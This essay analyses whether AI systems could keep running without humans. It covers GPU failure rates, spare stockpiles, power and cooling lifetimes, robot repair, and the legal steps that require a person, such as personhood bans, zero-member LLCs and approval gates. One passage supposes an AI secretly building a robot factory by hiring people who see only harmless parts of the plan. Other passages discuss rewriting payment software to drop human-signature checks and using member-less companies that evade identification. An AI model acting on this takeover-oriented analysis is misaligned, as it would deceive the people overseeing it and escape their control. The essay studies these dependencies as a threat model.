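Evidence on how long GPUs last is mostly old. The Titan supercomputer ran 18,688 of them from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses a study of Titan to put average GPU life at 2.8 years, which implies a failure rate of about 30% a year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, notes that in the same study more than 95% of GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine survived for three years. After six years, survival ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on how close the GPUs were to the cold air. Some of the disagreement may arise because the 2.8-year average covers only GPUs that failed.

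An AFP story that SpaceDaily carried in December 2025 gives an annual failure rate of 9%, from Meta's work on Llama. This figure probably counts interruptions that Meta traced to GPUs, so the share of chips that died may be lower. The choice among these rates makes a large difference to the example:

| Chips failing per year | Time at full strength with 200,000 spares | Time to halve after that | Chips left after 20 years |
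|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 years | 14 years | 449,000 |
| 9% | 2.2 years | 8 years | 202,000 |
| 30% | 8 months | 2.3 years | 3,000 |

Critics of AI spending often give chips a useful life of only two or three years, but that is partly an estimate of how long they stay profitable to run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip can become uneconomical once newer ones do far more with the same electricity. If no newer chips were coming, AIs would have good reason to keep the old ones. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that, even with newer chips available, it had never retired a working A100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020 (Fintool).

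Chips improve quickly, so companies also have little reason to store them for years. The Korean cluster had three spare machines for every 60 in use, enough for one year of replacements if 5% failed annually. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that large systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. Data centers may therefore hold a useful reserve even if no one plans for a world without people.

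### Servers that nobody could reach

In 2018 Microsoft lowered a steel tube containing 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. The experiment, called Project Natick, tested whether a data center could work without anyone replacing parts. Failed servers stayed offline. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land.

The engineers thought this was mainly because they had filled the tube with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and because nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. If they were right, removing people could make some hardware last longer. If AI chips failing at 5% a year benefited as much, the 200,000 spares in the example would last 32 years instead of four.

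Results from servers installed in 2018 may not hold for AI chips, which run much hotter. The test was also too short to show how the servers would age, although Microsoft designed the system to run for up to five years without maintenance. People on land still monitored the servers and ran the grid that powered them. Microsoft has since shelved the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*.

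Leaving dead chips in place can be affordable even at higher failure rates. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) calculates that if 10% of the units in a data center in space fail permanently each year and nobody repairs them, computing costs about 27% more over five years than if nothing failed. At 20% a year, it costs 58% more.

### Why power and cooling may fail first

Losing one chip barely affects a data center with a million of them, but the center may have only a few large transformers and cooling loops. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) identifies power problems as the leading cause of serious outages, at 56%. Cooling came second in the institute's 2024 survey, according to FOSS Force's *Power Issues Cause Most Data Center Outages, Followed by Cooling* (2024). Fewer than half of the operators in the 2026 survey reported an outage in the previous three years, but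 they had staff to prevent and end outages.

Power and cooling equipment usually lasts longer than computers. Transformer Technology's *The $30 Billion Risk No One's Talking About* puts the operating life of power transformers at up to 40 years, but the average transformer installed in the United States is almost 41 years old. Turyshev's assumed lifetimes for a settlement in space are based on engineering judgment rather than measurement.

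| Equipment | Expected life | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5–6 years | Amazon's planning, 2026 |
| Data centers | 20–30 years | Amazon's planning, 2026 |
| Power transformers | up to 40 years | industry data |
| Power equipment in a space settlement | 20 years (range 10–30) | Turyshev's assumption |
| Cooling equipment in a space settlement | 25 years (range 15–50) | Turyshev's assumption |
| Industrial machines, vehicles and tools in a space settlement | 20 years (range 10–30) | Turyshev's assumption |

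These lifetimes usually assume maintenance. A gas turbine can run for decades, but only if somebody replaces its blades and other hot parts every few years, and it stops at once if the gas supply fails. Solar panels would probably do better without people, since they have no moving parts and often carry warranties of 25 years or more. But the inverters that convert their current tend to wear out sooner.

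The first failure can also come early even when parts have a long average life. Suppose a data center needs ten particular parts to run, and each fails at random once every 40 years on average. The first failure will come after four years on average. In the earlier example, the AIs would still have a full set of chips then, but no way to power or cool them.

Even with people at work, the average wait in the United States in mid-2025 was 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. One broker told the magazine there was no real shortage and he could deliver in 12 to 14 months. AIs without people would need enough spares to cover the wait, and many more if they first had to build the transformer factory.

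### How many spares are enough

For parts that fail at random, a stockpile needs more spares than the average number of failures. Turyshev considers a settlement that has 20 identical units, each lasting 30 years on average, and must go five years without deliveries. On average, 3.3 units would fail in that time. With three spares, the chance of running out would be about 43%, and reducing it below 1% would take eight spares. If the settlement could repair failed units within about five weeks, one spare would be enough.

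Larger systems need proportionally fewer spares, because units that fail early tend to be offset by units that last longer. But this works only if failures are independent. If the 20 units and their eight spares all came from the same faulty batch, the spares might fail too.

As in the lunar designs, the last 1% of a factory's mass can keep it completely dependent on imports. Turyshev gives electronics, seals and catalysts as examples. Without imports, the factory can run only as long as its stock of these items lasts. A few tons of small parts are much easier to store than thousands of tons of steel, but the factory could still stop if one of them is overlooked or deteriorates in storage.

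### Growing on a fixed stock

Stocks can maintain an AI population for a while, but they can't support much growth. If the population in the first example grew by 10% a year and needed chips in proportion, its 200,000 spares would last about 15 months instead of four years. If it doubled every year, they would last three months. Once the spares are gone, software efficiency gains of about 5% a year would make up for the chips that fail.

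The industry the AIs were trying to complete would also wear out while they built it. In one of Turyshev's examples, a settlement starts with 3,000 tons of equipment, needs 30,000, and loses about 5% of what it has to wear each year. If it makes 3,000 tons a year, it reaches the target in 13 years, four years later than it would without wear. If it makes 1,000 tons a year, it never gets beyond 19,900, because it eventually loses as much each year as it makes. AIs in that position would fail to complete their industry however many chips they had stockpiled.

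### Who installs the spares

A spare part is useless until somebody or something installs it. This is easier for chips because owners can install spares in advance, and software at the Korean cluster already moves work to spare machines. Automatic recovery there succeeded in a third of cases, compared with an eighth for manual recovery.

AI could also do much of the diagnosis. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines, some of which were corrupting calculations without reporting an error. Each investigation took people between several hours and several days. But faster diagnosis doesn't help much when parts are missing. In an example from Turyshev, cutting diagnosis from eight hours to one shortens a repair from 18 hours to 11. If the part takes 30 days to arrive, the same improvement shortens the repair from 738 hours to 731.

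Other equipment needs physical work. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates that a one-megawatt data center in space, with parts designed for robots to replace, would need about 70 repairs a year for failed or worn-out parts, plus 323 to 349 planned replacements. A one-gigawatt center would need a thousand times as many. Even if robots could handle 999 of every 1,000 jobs, about 400 a year would still need outside help. AIs could skip many of the planned replacements, though, if they had no better hardware to install.

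Robots that could do all this work would also be part of the stock, and might wear out fastest. If they lasted two years on average and the AIs couldn't repair them or make more, only about 8% would still work after five years. So making and repairing robots would have to be among the first gaps the AIs closed, even if they had enough chips to last twenty years.

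## Legal and financial steps that require a human

An AI system with enough robots to install its own spare parts still couldn't own them. Only a legal person can own property, which means a human being or an organization, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties. Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), for example, no governmental body in the state may recognize AI as a legal person, and that includes the courts. Other rules call for a person at other points:

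| Step | Rule | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Utah's ban on legal personhood for AI | own it, or set up a company that does |
| Signing a contract | the federal E-Sign Act accepts contracts made by software if its actions are legally attributable to the person they bind | be bound by the contract, or set up a company that is |
| Opening a company's bank account | a US Treasury rule makes banks identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it | give a name and prove it |
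| Serving as a director | Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human | sit on the board |
| Holding an air pollution permit | federal Clean Air Act rules require a responsible official to certify that applications and reports are true, accurate and complete | make reasonable inquiries, then sign |
| Answering in court | federal law lets parties appear in person or through a lawyer, and the Supreme Court holds that companies need a lawyer | represent the company |

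Most of these rules require very little human work. A company can own a data center, and software can make its contracts without anyone reading them. One willing person could be the only director, prove their identity to the bank and sign the permit reports. The company would also need a lawyer whenever someone sued it.

A few rules require more human involvement. American nuclear regulations have long required a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running. In September 2026, California barred employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline someone and lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

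Payment systems for AI agents also trace purchases back to people. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a shopper who is present approves the exact basket and price with a cryptographic signature. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later signs a statement of what it may buy and within what limits, so one signature can cover purchases the shopper never sees. The signed record helps banks and merchants work out who should bear the loss if something goes wrong.

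### Legal personality for AI in 2026

In 2022 Idaho passed the first American law denying personhood to AI, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). The law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah followed in 2024. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). North Dakota's legislature removed a ban on AI personhood from its bill before passing it, and the final version only defined "person", Liebman explains, though The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists the state with the others.

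Other bills have stalled or are still pending. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but by June its sponsor hoped to bring back some of his ideas in a later session, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations* (2026). An Ohio bill, still in committee in April, goes further than the laws already in force. It would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Its sponsor mainly wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying the AI did it, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

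Some governments, however, are considering legal entities that AI could run. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal for a legal entity run by an AI agent, which could, under a regulator's supervision, sign contracts, own property and be sued. In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a draft law that would create a corporate category for AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

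The economic objection to such entities is that nobody may be able to pay for the harm they do. The lawyer Claudio Zucca points out in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026) that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split a business among many of them, each with little money to lose in a lawsuit. If they all ran on the same model, one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI personhood altogether and call for natural persons to stay in control (*The Rights Monster*, 2026).

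### Companies with no human members

An AI system might not need to be a legal person if it could control a company that already is one. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposes a way to do this. A human or an existing company first has to found a limited liability company (LLC). The founder then writes an operating agreement that commits the LLC to follow a piece of software's decisions, and withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members. The software doesn't have to be intelligent.

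A model law that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. Critics reply that courts would find a way to stop him, because the result is too far outside legal experience, because judges would fear a robot takeover, or because law exists to promote human rights. Bayern rejects these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says such companies would be very hard for regulators to prevent because founders can choose among many legal structures and jurisdictions.

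Bayern (2019) suggests that requiring one human member might change little, because that person could have only a formal power to change the operating agreement, or could sign away even that. An LLC could also have thousands of members who can act only unanimously and so, in practice, never act. He adds that one permissive jurisdiction is probably enough, because courts elsewhere usually decide a company's internal affairs under the law of the place where it was formed.

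LoPucki (2021), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works and considers it dangerous. LoPucki expects companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime, and doubts that governments could identify them, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their real owners to it, which makes identifying them even harder.

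The state bans don't clearly block this route, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. Liebman cites an article in which Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations operated through AI. Ohio's proposed ban on AI in leadership positions would address the problem more directly.

Banking rules may be the larger obstacle. A company with no members has no large owners for a bank to identify, but it still has to name one individual who helps run it. Bayern thought software could do business without the traditional financial system by holding Bitcoin, but that helps only with suppliers who accept Bitcoin.

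### Approval steps that outlast the work around them

Companies add approval steps of their own. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) studies the internal reviews, such as legal, security and purchasing checks, that a project has to pass before a company buys or builds software. Canale argues that the company will still need these decisions, but that people don't have to do the work of reaching them.

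He tested this on 300 fictional projects. An ordinary program that applied the written rules passed all 1,700 reviews. The best of three language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fully passed 95% of its reviews but fully passed every review on only 77% of projects. The projects came with well-organized facts and precise rules, which real companies often lack.

The language models could also conditionally approve a project, within limits set in advance. The software that enforced the limits rejected 466 of Gemini's 864 requests to do so. People can therefore keep authority over a decision by setting limits once, without being there when a model reaches them.

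Automating most reviews may still save little human labor. Suppose people handle only the hardest 20% of cases, which used to take twice as long as the average case and so made up 40% of the work. If these cases now take 50% longer because the reviewer first has to find out what the software did, they take up 60% of the original total hours. Spending a tenth of the old time checking each of the other cases brings the total to 66%. In Canale's own illustrations, software handles about 77% of cases, and the number of full-time workers falls from 140 to 44 under favorable assumptions or rises to 169 under unfavorable ones.

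How much a required signature slows a business depends on what the signer does before signing. If a company makes a million decisions a year and someone spends an hour on each, it needs about 500 full-time signers. At a minute each, it needs about eight. If a single signature can authorize all the decisions in advance, the requirement hardly limits growth.

### What would happen if nobody were left

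If a plague killed everyone, none of these legal requirements would stop the machines, because there would be no court to reject an AI's claim to a power station and no inspector to close the station for lack of a permit. But the AIs would still have to replace a transformer if it failed. Legal steps that require a human therefore add nothing to the removal loss when everyone is gone, but the loss can stay at 100% if repairs still require one.

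If every company director and permit official resigned while the police, banks and courts carried on, many companies would have to stop operating until the posts were filled. But directors would be easy to replace, because almost any adult can serve as one. The power of directors and officials also depends on other people continuing to enforce the rules that require their signatures.

Some requirements could outlast people if engineers built them into machines. A payment network that rejects purchases without a human's signature would keep rejecting them after the last human died. AIs would then have to rewrite the software or manage without payments. Either would probably be easy for AIs that could run power stations and chip plants.

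While people are alive and enforcing the law, these steps can slow AI-run activity or expose it. An AI secretly trying to build a robot factory would need people to open accounts, apply for permits and appear in court. Any of these people might ask questions or go to the police. But an AI with money could hire people who don't ask questions, and each might see only a harmless part of the plan.

Legal requirements can make AI look more dependent on people than it is, just as the labor agreement that kept firemen on diesel locomotives made the locomotives look more dependent on firemen than they were. A legislature can repeal a requirement with one vote, so legal dependence could end suddenly without any change in what machines can do.

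### How long institutions could delay automation

Cotra thinks automation within the AI industry would lag behind capability by no more than a couple of years, and she gives several reasons. The industry isn't a heavily regulated consumer industry, and its culture favors new technology. AI companies are already automating their own research as aggressively as they can. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the supply chain. If the last capabilities take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the work, so the new ones will be quick to install.

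In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace of societal change to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast AI improves. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They don't regard such delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster.

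The two forecasts overlap only partly, because Cotra discusses one industry and Kapoor and colleagues discuss all of society. Drug developers have to wait for patients' bodies to respond to a new drug, while a chipmaker can usually replace a technician with a robot without asking a regulator. Governments can also waive their own rules. Utah Code (2024) lets the state sign agreements that permit a company to use AI despite a law that might impede that use, even though Utah is one of the states that deny AI personhood.

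Cotra's argument is strongest for AI research and chip design, and weaker for the rest of the supply chain. Power stations, mines and transmission lines need permits, even if an AI company owns them. Permit delays can also prolong dependence on human physical labor. If a permit dispute holds up a robot factory for three years, people have to keep doing the robots' work for three more years, however capable the software has become.
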